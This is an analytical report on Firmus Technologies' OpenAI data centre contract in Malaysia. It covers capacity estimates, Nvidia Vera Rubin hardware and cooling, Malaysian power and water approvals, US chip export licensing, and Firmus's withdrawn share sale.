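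The figure is surprisingly high for a company at this stage. The largest of the Tasmanian sites, 288 MW at Bell Bay, was still waiting for planning permission at the end of August. The three sites in northern Tasmania total 430 MW, according to The Bull, but the electricity supply contract that Aurora Energy (2026) announced in March rises to a maximum of 104 MW, about a quarter of that. If the 900 MW includes all the Tasmanian sites, customers have signed for a good deal of capacity that has neither a building nor an announced power supply.

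Firmus might have calculated the 900 MW figure in other ways. w.media lists two further projects in South Australia, at Tailem Bend and Stirling North, which Sean's total does not appear to include. Firmus also did not say whether it was counting IT megawatts or gross megawatts, which include cooling. The announcement does not break the figure down by customer or site.

### An estimate for Malaysia

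Firmus gave no capacity for either Malaysian site, but published figures for the other locations allow a rough estimate. Sean lists 865 MW as planned or under construction, including 360 MW in Batam. Subtracting Batam's share and The Bull's figure of 430 MW for northern Tasmania leaves 75 MW for Malaysia.

The weak point is Tasmania. w.media lists three projects there: St Leonards, which is the Launceston campus, Bell Bay and Wesley Vale. The first is 84 MW and the second 288 MW, so Wesley Vale would be about 58 MW if these are the three sites in The Bull's total. But Firmus spoke of five sites under development altogether. Two are in Malaysia and one is on Batam, which leaves room for only two in Australia. The estimate for Malaysia changes a great deal with the Tasmanian sites that Sean's total includes:

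| Tasmanian sites in the total | Their capacity | Left for Malaysia (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| St Leonards, Bell Bay and Wesley Vale | 430 MW | 75 MW |
| St Leonards and Bell Bay | 372 MW | 133 MW |
| St Leonards and Wesley Vale | 142 MW | 363 MW |
| St Leonards only | 84 MW | 421 MW |

The two lower estimates are more likely. At 363 MW or more, Malaysia would be larger than Batam, and Firmus would have had good reason to tell investors. The Bull, writing about the share sale in October, treated Batam and Tasmania as the two flagship projects and mentioned Malaysia only among the additional sites. At 75 MW, each Malaysian site would be slightly smaller than the one in Melbourne.

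Malaysia's share could also be more than 75 MW. Melbourne and Batam together account for about 400 MW of the contracted total, so about 500 MW must be elsewhere. If Malaysia has only 75 MW, customers must have signed for nearly all of the Tasmanian capacity, but the announcement names no customer there. A larger Malaysian share would explain the total without customers in Tasmania.

These figures are for the whole sites, and OpenAI's share could be smaller. The usual price for contracts of five years or more is US$9.7 million to US$18.7 million per megawatt per year. At that price, OpenAI would pay Firmus roughly US$0.7 billion to US$2.5 billion a year if it took all 75 MW to 133 MW. Even the low end is about 14 times Firmus's revenue for the year to June 2026. Five years at the top of the range would cost OpenAI about US$12 billion, less than 2 per cent of the US$730.4 billion it had committed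 to its main suppliers by November.

### "A producer of intelligence"

Tim Rosenfield, Firmus's co-chief executive, said the partnership marked the moment when Asia-Pacific became "a producer of intelligence, not just a consumer of it". The Next Web disputed this, because the chips and the customer are American and Malaysia provides only the site and its power. It considers Malaysia's new position in somebody else's supply chain a real economic gain, but not the production of intelligence.

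Sachin Katti, OpenAI's vice-president of compute strategy, said the demand comes from the company's users worldwide. Katti was talking about products people already use, which suggests OpenAI mainly wants the capacity for inference, though neither company ruled out training. Some of the output will go to users in Asia, and Malaysia will in effect export the rest.

Rosenfield's description can reasonably be defended. Iceland mines no bauxite, but it is an aluminium producer because it smelts imported material with its own power. By the same standard, Malaysia will produce AI output once the sites open, because computers there will turn local electricity into tokens, even though the chips and the model come from abroad.

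Malaysia provides the land and power, but other Asia-Pacific countries also contribute. Firmus, a Sydney company, will run the sites. It makes its HyperCubes in regional New South Wales. These prefabricated units house the racks along with cooling and electrical equipment. According to w.media, Firmus agreed shortly before the announcement to buy Benmax's fabrication, design and projects businesses for A$300 million. The purchase should bring more of that work inside the company. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them and South Korean companies supply much of the memory.

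These points weaken the other half of Rosenfield's claim, that September 2026 was the turning point. If factories and data centres make a region a producer, Asia-Pacific became one years ago. Firmus had been renting out AI chips in Singapore since 2023, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI also develop their own models.

OpenAI owns the model, sets the price that users pay and decides what work to send to the machines in Malaysia. When the contract ends, it can move that work to another country. Neither company announced that any of the capacity would be reserved for Malaysian users, so a university in Kuala Lumpur may get no better access to OpenAI's models than one in Berlin.

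The income will also be spread unevenly. Sean expects Nvidia, the landlords and the builders to be paid first, and Firmus to earn its margin last, from 2027 onwards. Rosenfield is right about where the computing will happen, but the contract does not bring Asia-Pacific any closer to making its own AI, which is what most people would take "a producer of intelligence" to mean.

### The Australian AI Access Program

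In the same announcement, Firmus said it "intends to establish" an Australian AI Access Program for eligible researchers and organisations. The program would support uses of AI in science, education, agriculture, energy and resource efficiency, and climate resilience. Firmus has its headquarters in Australia, but OpenAI is not renting anything from it there.

techpartner.news understood this to mean access to computing capacity. Firmus's own wording is looser, promising only to "support" those who qualify, and that could also mean money, training or technical help. Firmus did not explain who would be eligible or whether they would have to pay. The proposal is Firmus's alone, and OpenAI made no commitment to it.

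The Next Web noted that the program had no budget, allocated capacity or start date. Firmus does not appear to have announced any of these since. It withdrew its share sale a month later and has been looking for money to build its data centres, so a program that brings in little or no revenue is unlikely to be its top priority.

Firmus would also have to find the chips. It ordered 18,500 processors for Melbourne, its only operating site in Australia, and rented about 18,400 of them to one customer. These rounded figures leave about 100 processors, or fewer than two racks. Those could still be useful to a few research groups, but they fall far short of the access for universities and companies across the country that Firmus described in October 2025. A larger program would probably have to wait for the Launceston site, now due to open in 2027, and would require Firmus to reserve capacity there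 that it could otherwise rent out.

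## What has to be built: the chips, the cooling and the power

Firmus plans to equip its Malaysian sites with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 racks it bought for Melbourne. Each NVL72 rack is a cabinet of computers that uses the electricity of well over a hundred homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so a large part of the construction work is bringing power in and carrying heat away.

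### The Vera Rubin NVL72

Each rack holds 72 Rubin graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the calculation, and 36 Vera central processors, which prepare the data and distribute the work. NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of fast memory for each GPU, or 20.7 terabytes for the rack. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about half a terabyte at four bits per parameter. That leaves most of the rack's fast memory for users' conversations.

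The memory's speed matters more than its size because the processors have to read a large part of the model from memory for each token they write. Each Rubin GPU can read 19.2 terabytes a second. Hashrate Index's *nvidia vera rubin reference architecture* gives about 8 terabytes a second for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor.

Operators split a large model across many GPUs, which must exchange partial results for every token. Nvidia's NVLink connections give each GPU 3 terabytes a second of bandwidth within a rack, compared with 0.45 terabytes a second over the network between racks. Engineers therefore try to fit each running copy of a model inside a single rack, where the 72 GPUs can work almost like one large processor.

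Nvidia advertises that the Vera Rubin NVL72 produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, at a tenth of the cost per token. It compared the two systems using a Chinese model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, with about 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, and it warns that the figures may change. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical write-up that separates Nvidia's specifications from its marketing, cautions that such benchmark claims might depend on specific optimisation.

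The tenfold figure also looks high given the hardware. Hashrate Index puts the rack's power at roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts (kW), against 120 to 130 kW for the GB200. Ten times the tokens per megawatt would therefore mean 15 to 19 times the tokens per rack, from memory that is only 2.4 times as fast. The rest would have to come from faster arithmetic, better links and software, and a test that suits the new machine, so OpenAI's average gain will probably be smaller.

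Nvidia did not publish the same comparison for the GB300. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025), the GB300 is about 50 per cent faster than the GB200. If it were also 50 per cent better per megawatt, the gain Nvidia claims would shrink to nearly seven times when measured against the GB300. Nvidia also quotes a 35-fold gain for very large models, but that requires a second type of rack, the Groq 3 LPX, which Firmus did not mention for Malaysia.

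### Whether the racks are arriving on time

At an event in Tokyo, Jensen Huang rejected July 2026 reports that manufacturing problems could delay Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). On 17 November, Nvidia announced that the NVL72 had shipped and that its plans were on track. Vera Rubin brought in US$20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, its first (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

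Deliveries of Rubin processors are nevertheless running somewhat late. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* reported on 29 November that the Japanese bank Nomura had cut its estimate of 2026 deliveries by 19 per cent, to 1.63 million processors. Nomura blamed defects in the new memory chips, a shortage of capacity at the Taiwanese factories that join memory to processors, and the difficulty of cooling such dense racks.

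Nomura cut its forecast for NVL72 racks much less, from 62,000 to 60,000. That forecast presumably includes the older GB200 and GB300 racks, since 60,000 racks would hold 4.3 million processors. The 19 per cent cut is therefore the better guide to Vera Rubin.

A delay from late 2026 to early 2027 would not by itself hold up the work in Malaysia, where Firmus has until September 2028. Competition for Nvidia's racks may be a bigger problem. Nomura expects SpaceX and the neoclouds to take 55 to 60 per cent of them in 2027, and SpaceX alone plans to add about 10 GW that year. Firmus is a small buyer by comparison, though it helps that Nvidia is one of its shareholders.

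### Warm water, DSX and the HyperCube

Air can't carry away 200 kW of heat from a single rack, so Nvidia cools the whole rack with liquid, which runs through metal plates on the chips. If the liquid warms by 10°C on the way through, a 210 kW rack needs a flow of about five litres of water per second.

Nvidia designed the rack for water that enters at 45°C, which is well above the outdoor temperature in Malaysia even on a hot afternoon. The operator can therefore pump the heated water through dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, and let the outside air cool it. A conventional site in the tropics would need chillers, which use a lot of electricity, or cooling towers, which evaporate water. Nvidia says dry coolers leave more of a site's power for producing tokens.

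The rack's electricity supply also has to cope with sudden changes in demand. When thousands of GPUs train a model together, they often pause and restart at the same moment, which can make a site's demand jump by megawatts. Nvidia builds components into the rack that absorb part of these swings before they reach the grid.

Nvidia's DSX platform extends the design from the rack to the whole site. The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus targets $2bn ASX IPO* (2026) describes DSX as a reference architecture for dense AI computing, meaning a standard plan for how the parts fit together. In Malaysia, Firmus will use it to connect the Vera Rubin racks to its own HyperCubes.

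Firmus's contribution to the hardware is the HyperCube, which it describes as a physical module for 32 NVL racks. That works out at 2,304 processors. If a module holds the same number of Vera Rubin racks, those racks will need about 6 to 7 MW. Firmus prefabricates the modules in New South Wales, so it can build them while workers prepare the ground in Malaysia. This should save time, though the modules then have to travel by sea.

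*Firmus Technologies*, by Benmax, the engineering company that helped develop the HyperCube, describes the 2022 version as immersion-cooled. Nvidia's racks now arrive with their own liquid cooling, so Firmus has had to adapt. In *Firmus / Sustainable Metal Cloud (SMC)*, a review for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel call most of Firmus's immersion experience "misguided, and now wasted", but rate its engineers among the few in the industry with the necessary skill. They rated Firmus Silver overall, below Gold and Platinum.

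Firmus also uses software to run its sites. Its chief technology officer, Daniel Kearney, says in Eco News' *Firmus Technologies Group Selects VAST AI Operating System* that the software adjusts to the chips' performance, their temperature, and the price of electricity. Such software could save money by shifting flexible work to hours when electricity is cheaper, but it would help less with requests from OpenAI's users, who expect an immediate answer.

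### How much energy and water the design saves

Firmus and its partners have published several conflicting figures for how much energy Firmus saves. FB Rice's *How Firmus Technologies is delivering a cool solution in a hot market* reports a PUE as low as 1.1 at Firmus's existing sites. That is an overhead of 10 per cent, compared with the 3 per cent Rosenfield gave for the early immersion design. The table uses a PUE of 1.1 to show how wasteful the competing data centre would have to be for each claim to hold.

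| Claim | Compared with | PUE the competitor would need |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 per cent less power loss (FB Rice) | air-cooled sites in the same places | 1.17 |
| Up to 50 per cent less energy (Benmax) | traditional data centres | 2.2 |
| Up to 60 per cent less energy (The Next Web) | conventional air-cooled sites | 2.75 |

The 40 per cent claim is quite believable. The 60 per cent claim would require a competitor that uses far more electricity for cooling and losses than for computing, and few data centres built in the past decade are that inefficient. Firmus may also be including other savings, such as the electricity used by fans inside air-cooled servers, which PUE counts as part of the computing.

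Firmus promises "transformative reductions" in water use without saying what they are measured against. Dry coolers use very little water, so a large saving over a site with cooling towers is plausible. The saving at the Malaysian sites will depend on which kind of cooling Firmus installs there.

None of these figures is an independent measurement. Benmax is hardly neutral, because it helped design the HyperCube and Firmus has agreed to buy several of its businesses. In Singapore, Firmus won an industry award for converting existing data halls, according to The Digital Insider's *Singapore-based Firmus wins recognition for AI data centre design*, but the award does not verify the figures. HTX, a Singapore government technology agency, agreed in May 2025 to research liquid cooling with Firmus, but its announcement, *Protecting Singapore and the planet* (2025), gives only aims, not results.

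The comparison with air-cooled sites is also becoming less useful. Anyone who buys a Vera Rubin rack has to cool it with liquid, so Firmus's competitors will get much of the same saving. OpenAI would learn more by comparing Firmus's site with another liquid-cooled site that runs the same racks in a similar climate.

### From 100 MW to a number of processors

OpenAI's share of the Malaysian capacity has not been published, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that the site draws 100 MW from the grid, has a PUE of 1.1, and uses racks that draw 210 kW each, the middle of Hashrate Index's range. It also assumes that a tenth of the electricity for computing equipment goes to storage, networking and ordinary servers, which is a guess.

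| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Power from the grid | 100 MW |
| Divide by 1.1 to remove cooling and electrical losses | about 91 MW |
| Set aside a tenth for other equipment | about 82 MW |
| Divide by 210 kW per rack | about 390 racks |
| Multiply by 72 | about 28,000 processors |

That would fill about 12 HyperCubes. It is almost exactly the size of a national AI project in Japan for which Nvidia is supplying 27,500 Rubin GPUs.

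The estimated number of processors depends most on how much power each rack uses. At 190 kW per rack the site would hold about 31,000 processors, and at 230 kW about 26,000. A poorer PUE of 1.3 would reduce the original estimate of 28,000 to about 24,000.

Nvidia's own figure is much higher, at 40,000 GPUs for a 100 MW site that uses DSX and an option called MaxLPS. Even if cooling used no power, that would leave only 180 kW per rack, less than the lowest figure in Hashrate Index's range. Nvidia probably assumes that the operator limits the racks' power, or that the racks rarely all reach their maximum at once. An operator can fit in more GPUs this way, but each may run a little slower at busy times.

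Firmus has spoken of up to 170,000 processors and 360 MW at Batam, which doesn't fit either figure. That is about 470 processors per megawatt, while Nvidia's most optimistic figure is 400. The 360 MW may exclude cooling, or some of the processors may be an older type that uses less power. The same uncertainty applies to Malaysia. If the two sites there have 75 MW to 133 MW together, the range that seemed most likely from Firmus's other figures, they would hold roughly 21,000 to 37,000 processors.

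Nvidia's product page gives no price for a rack, so the cost has to be estimated from figures for whole sites. At Huang's figure of US$50 million per megawatt, 100 MW would cost about US$5 billion, or nearly US$13 million for each of the 390 racks. This includes the building, power equipment and cooling, so the computing hardware alone would cost less, though it would probably still account for most of the total.

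Firmus's 2025 budget for its Australian programme works out at about US$30 million per megawatt. At that rate, the same site would cost US$3 billion. Huang's figure is more recent and probably safer to use. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year starting in early 2027, when Firmus may well be buying for Malaysia.

### From a signed contract to a working site

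After signing a customer, a developer has to secure a grid connection and planning permission, put up or refit a building, and install the power and cooling equipment. When the racks arrive, technicians connect them to the liquid cooling and the network, check for leaks, and run the chips at full load to find the faulty ones before the customer takes over. Some of this work can overlap, but a sensible developer brings in the racks as late as possible, because they are the most expensive part and lose value while they sit unused.

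Electricity supply often delays data centres, and it reportedly held up OpenAI's Korean project. Some developers generate their own power to avoid the wait, but this can cause other problems. Elon Musk's company xAI ran 35 gas turbines at its Tennessee data centre. The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world’s largest data centres?* describes the turbines as illegal, and their use led to a long legal fight with the federal environment agency and local residents.

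The NSW Government's *Southern Hemisphere's biggest data centre gets the green light* describes a 12-month approval as "efficient and timely". If the Malaysian sites still had to apply for permission and approval took as long, half of Firmus's 24 months would be gone before building started. Firmus has not said whether either site already has permission or a building.

Firmus's own delays have come mostly from construction. Its Launceston site fell behind schedule while the halls were still being built, even though it too has a modular design that uses prefabricated parts.

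Even the Melbourne site, where the building already existed, seems to have opened about four months late. Workers were still adding cooling units to the roof in the months before the chips were due, so the cooling and electrical work is more likely to have caused the delay than a shortage of processors. The HyperCube is meant to speed up this work, so Malaysia will be a good test of it.

Until November 2026, getting the chips into Malaysia looked like one of the more predictable steps. The United States then began to require an export licence for advanced chips sent there, according to The Star's *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia* (2026). News broke on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia and three neighbouring countries, including Indonesia, where Firmus is building the Batam campus. It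 was unclear whether the halt would be temporary, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). A short halt would do little harm to sites that may not need racks for a year or more, but a long one could leave Firmus with finished halls and no servers to install.

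## Why Malaysia: electricity, water, permits and American chip rules

Data centre companies came to Malaysia largely because Singapore, Southeast Asia's digital hub, had no room for them. Singapore imports both water and power. In 2019, when data centres were using 7 per cent of its electricity, it stopped allowing new ones, according to Fortune (2025). Developers moved across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor, where land was cheap, energy was abundant and the government wanted the investment.

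Singapore lifted the ban in 2022 and invited applications for a small amount of new capacity. In July 2023 it announced the first approvals, which gave four operators a total of about 80 MW, roughly the capacity of Firmus's Launceston campus alone.

Johor also gave developers a short fibre link to Singapore, where many of the region's undersea cables land. Kuala Lumpur, where Sean places Firmus's Malaysian capacity, is about 300 km further north, which adds roughly three milliseconds to a signal's round trip. Chatbot users would not notice the difference.

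### How much Malaysia has approved

The minister Fadillah Yusof told parliament that data centre projects in Malaysia had approval for 12.3 GW of electricity supply as of August 2026. The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) also gives the government's projection that the sector's demand will peak at 8.39 GW by 2030, about two-thirds of the approved supply. Sites take years to fill, and some approved projects will never open.

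Even 8.39 GW is equal to about 40% of the 2024 peak demand in Peninsular Malaysia, which includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur and peaked at about 20 GW.

When OpenAI signed with Firmus, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported about 143 approved projects worth more than RM144 billion in *算力大战烧到东南亚，OpenAI签下Firmus大单* (2026). It said capacity could double to about 2,055 MW in 2026 and that Johor had about 80 per cent of operating capacity.

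The 2,055 MW figure is plausible as running capacity. Capacity would have to grow about 42 per cent a year from that level to reach the government's 2030 projection, which is fast but slower than the doubling reported for 2026. The count of 143 projects is also plausible, since 12.3 GW divided among them averages 86 MW each.

The RM144 billion figure is too low for the approved capacity. At about four ringgit to the US dollar, it is US$36 billion, or less than US$3 million per approved megawatt, which is too little to build a data centre. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. Johor alone drew US$35 billion after Singapore's moratorium, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). The ringgit figure is probably older or covers only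 some of the projects. The same Chinese article also gives Firmus's six-year revenue forecast for Batam as an annual one, so its other numbers need checking.

Firmus's two Malaysian sites, estimated at 75 MW to 133 MW, would take about 1 per cent of the approved supply. They would make little difference to Malaysia's national totals but a noticeable one for the local substation and council.

### What a new site needs

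A developer needs a supply agreement with Tenaga Nasional, the utility that runs the grid in Peninsular Malaysia. In 2023, Tenaga Nasional introduced a fast track for data centres that it said could connect a site in about 12 months. A Firmus site on the fast track could have power well within the 24-month target if the nearby substation and lines had spare capacity.

Getting power on time matters more to Firmus than the electricity tariff. A site that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about US$88 million at an illustrative price of 10 US cents each. The usual rent for 100 MW on a long contract is US$970 million to US$1.87 billion a year. A tariff rise of a fifth would therefore cost less than 2 per cent of the rent, while a six-month wait for a connection would cost Firmus half a year's income.

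Large users can also buy renewable power directly from generators under the Corporate Renewable Energy Supply Scheme (CRESS). DayOne (2026), Firmus's partner in Batam, signed CRESS contracts in June with two Tenaga Nasional subsidiaries. The contracts cover about 1.5 GW of solar panels and 2.2 gigawatt-hours of batteries. DayOne already had a 21-year agreement for 500 MW and describes itself as Tenaga Nasional's largest customer.

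Solar panels in Malaysia average about a sixth of their maximum output over day and night, so 1.5 GW of them would power about 240 MW of data centres. A 100 MW site would need about 600 MW of panels, plus batteries or grid power after dark. Firmus has announced no renewable contract in Malaysia, though it made renewable power a selling point in Tasmania.

The amount of water a data centre needs depends on how it is cooled. Cooling towers that remove 100 MW of heat by evaporation use up about 3.6 million litres of water a day, roughly what 15,000 Malaysians use at home. The dry coolers that Nvidia's warm-water design allows would use almost none. Firmus would therefore have a much easier case to make to the water authorities with dry coolers, but it has not said it will use them in Malaysia.

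Federal and state governments both have a role in approving data centres. The federal trade ministry promised in July to approve projects only where there is also enough power and water for residents and local industry (The Star's *Government to approve data centre projects only if energy, water supply are* (2026)). States control land, and local councils grant planning permission. In Kuala Lumpur, a federal territory, City Hall grants it instead. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in November that strict environmental conditions were already in place (The Star's *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Anwar* (2026)).

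凤凰网 reported that the prime minister had confirmed a halt to new applications for data centres that do not serve AI, and that developers would have to show a clear AI benefit to get approval. The July and November statements describe conditions for data centres generally and neither confirm the halt nor rule it out.

Such a halt would probably help Firmus, because its sites will hold only AI equipment and fewer ordinary data centres would be competing with them for grid connections and water. The risk is that officials may define "benefit" as benefit to Malaysia. Firmus would then have to explain why a site that serves OpenAI's users around the world deserves the power.

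### Where the two sites are

Firmus has not published an address for either site. Sean's "Kuala Lumpur" is the most specific location available, but people often use the name for the whole urban area, most of which lies in the surrounding state of Selangor. Whether a site is in the city or in Selangor could determine who gives permission, but it matters less for water because the same company supplies both areas.

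Data centres have become harder to build in Selangor. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* (Jim and Azhar 2026) reports that the burden they place on communities has become a political issue there. In August, less than three weeks before Firmus announced its Malaysian sites, the developer of a proposed data centre in Kota Damansara, a Selangor suburb, withdrew its application after residents raised environmental and community concerns. The project is on hold (Ramanan 2026, Malaysiakini).

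Other companies have opened sites in the area. The Australian company NEXTDC launched a 65 MW facility in May at a cost of A$1 billion (Gliddon, 2026, *NEXTDC launches first international data centre in Kuala Lumpur*). Two sites of that size would together fall within the range estimated for Firmus.

The amount Firmus has to fund also depends on who owns the buildings. NEXTDC's figure of A$1 billion for 65 MW is about US$11 million per megawatt, excluding computers, which its customers supply. Jensen Huang's figure for a complete AI site was US$50 million per megawatt. If Firmus leases finished halls, its landlord pays for roughly a fifth of the total, whereas Firmus has to fund the full amount if it builds on its own land.

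According to Sean, Firmus owns some of its halls elsewhere and leases others. It has not disclosed which it will do in Malaysia. DayOne would be a natural landlord because the two companies already work together in Batam. But DayOne's two Malaysian campuses are in Johor, so either Firmus has another landlord or at least one site is not actually in Kuala Lumpur. Firmus has not announced planning approval for either site. Sachin Katti of OpenAI called them "new data centers", which suggests the buildings were not yet finished in September.

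### The American licence for chips

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Of the four countries where Firmus has sites, only Australia is not on the list.

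Until then, Firmus could have brought Nvidia's chips into Malaysia for OpenAI without a licence. The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system written by the Biden administration. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that an older licence requirement still applied to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate. Neither Firmus nor OpenAI is such a buyer.

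The new rule exempts American companies, but whether that helps Firmus depends on whom the US government regards as the recipient. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, says the exemption covers "ultimate consignees or end users" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods, which will be Firmus if it buys and runs the racks, as it does elsewhere. Firmus is headquartered in Sydney, and none of its several American shareholders is known to control it.

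OpenAI is American, so the exemption could still apply if OpenAI counts as the end user. It might, because it has sole use of the chips and decides what runs on them. But American export rules have traditionally defined an end user as someone who both receives and uses the goods, and OpenAI will only send work to the machines over a network.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over a network was not subject to its export rules. If renting time on a machine did not amount to receiving it, Firmus, which has the machine, is a more natural end user than OpenAI. Firmus's Malaysian sites therefore probably need a licence under the announced arrangement. The supplier that ships the racks would normally apply for it, using information from Firmus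 about the site and customer.

The companies could try to avoid this by changing who owns the chips:

| Arrangement | Licence needed to install the chips in Malaysia |
|---|---|
| Firmus owns and runs the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing | Probably, unless the US government treats OpenAI as the end user |
| OpenAI owns the chips, and Firmus houses and runs them | Probably not, if the shipper files the required reports |
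| Firmus rents a large amount of computing to a company with headquarters in China | Yes, under both parts of the rule |

The second arrangement would be awkward because OpenAI rents partly to avoid buying the equipment. Another American company could own the chips and lease them to Firmus, but the government might then judge the arrangement by who runs the chips rather than who owns them.

Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that exempt companies must file monthly reports. Morrison Foerster says this duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. For OpenAI's racks, that would most likely be Nvidia or the company that assembles the servers.

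The rule took effect at once, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS may still change it. Firmus has some time, since it may not need racks in Malaysia until late 2027 or 2028. Nvidia halted server shipments a week after the rule took effect, which suggests that suppliers are unsure too.

### Why Washington worries about Malaysia

The US government is concerned both that someone could ship Nvidia chips from Malaysia to China and that a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia over the internet.

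Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. Malaysia is separately investigating alleged chip re-exports, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). In May, Quartz (2026) described concern that Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy high-end processors there.

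Renting was easier for Chinese companies because American rules did not stop a data centre in Johor from giving them access to chips that Nvidia could not have shipped to China without a licence. BIS (2026) says the November rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The bureau fears that Chinese developers could use rented chips to train models that could help with weapons, espionage or cyberattacks.

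A licence is now required when a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. At the speeds Nvidia quotes for Vera Rubin, a single rack of 72 processors is close to the limit or above it.

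The limit does not affect OpenAI's share of the sites. It could affect any capacity that OpenAI leaves for others, because Firmus could rent a Chinese company little more than one rack without a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the limit applies jointly to data centres that share work as a single system. If Firmus connected Kuala Lumpur, Batam and Singapore in this way, it would have to add up its Chinese customers across all three.

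Operators that built for Chinese customers have much more to lose. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warns that the rule could expose weaknesses in Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand, in an industry already facing questions about finance and returns. Firmus might gain if those projects fail and their data halls or grid connections come up for sale.

Malaysia has reason to cooperate, because BIS says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tougher export rules. The Malaysian government has told data centres to comply, CNA reports. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Washington to explain the licence requirements and how the rule applies to data centres that provide services to third parties. Firmus plans to provide such a service to OpenAI, so the answer will matter to it. The answer may take a while because, according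 to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

### Malaysia's own permit, and Huawei

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports American AI chips or ships them through the country to get a permit from its trade ministry and give at least 30 days' notice. The rule is aimed at smuggling and does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia. Firmus would need a permit only if it later moved equipment out, for example from Kuala Lumpur to Batam.

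Hours before Firmus announced the OpenAI contract, news broke that Malaysia was considering chips from the Chinese company Huawei for a state AI project. According to The Next Web, Washington had warned Malaysia about American export controls. Those controls can cover Huawei's AI processors because the US government believes they rely on American technology.

The Next Web presented Malaysia's approach as a comfortable strategy of selling capacity to both sides and committing to neither. It looked less comfortable after November, because the United States can put pressure on Malaysia by delaying licenses for Nvidia's chips, without forbidding Huawei's. BIS cited the risk of diversion as its reason for the new rule, and there is no evidence that the Huawei project led to it. But Firmus now needs good relations between the American and Malaysian governments for as long as it imports equipment,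 including replacements.

### What Malaysia gains and gives up

The government's case for data centres rests mainly on the nearly US$100 billion of investment since 2021. DayOne alone expects its commitments in Malaysia to reach RM28 billion by the end of 2026. Data centres also give renewable developers customers who will sign 20-year contracts, which makes solar farms easier to finance. Malaysia wants renewables to reach 70 per cent of its generating capacity by 2050.

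Much of the money spent on an AI data centre in Malaysia goes abroad. If the building and its power and cooling equipment cost US$11 million of every US$50 million, nearly four-fifths of the money pays for computers that Malaysia does not make. Even less of Firmus's spending will stay in Malaysia, because the company prefabricates its cooling and electrical units in Australia.

Few of the jobs are likely to last. Firmus has given no figure for Malaysia, but it promised up to 20,700 direct jobs for 1.6 GW in Australia, or about 13 per megawatt. The same ratio would give the Malaysian sites about 1,000 to 1,700 jobs. Most would probably be construction jobs that end when the sites open, since a running data centre mainly needs technicians and guards.

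Jim and Azhar report that protests in 2026 over a data centre complex at the southern tip of Johor were the first of their kind in the country. Residents worry about water and about who pays for new power stations and lines. If data centres reach 8.39 GW, as the government projects, Tenaga Nasional will have to build a lot to supply them. Other customers could end up paying for part of it if the data centres use less than they reserved.

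OpenAI wants the Malaysian capacity for users around the world, so the power serves mostly foreign customers, and the benefit to Malaysia depends on what Firmus pays there in wages, taxes, rent and electricity bills. The same is true of factories that export their products, which Malaysia has welcomed for decades. But factories usually employ many more people for the electricity they use, which makes data centres' share of the grid harder to justify.

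## The share sale that failed, September and October 2026

Within about a week of announcing the OpenAI contract, Firmus began meeting investors about its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It was set to be the second-largest IPO in Australian history. Firmus planned to issue new shares, list them on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX), and use the money raised to pay for chips and data centres. It withdrew the offer on 9 October without selling any shares.

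### Investor meetings

Dina reported on 14 September that Firmus wanted to raise up to US$5 billion. In April it had been working on a float of US$2 billion. Companies usually begin a float with a roadshow, a tour of private meetings at which managers explain the business and banks find out roughly what price the big funds would pay. Firmus had not yet announced a price, a listing date or the free float, the portion of the shares that the public can trade.

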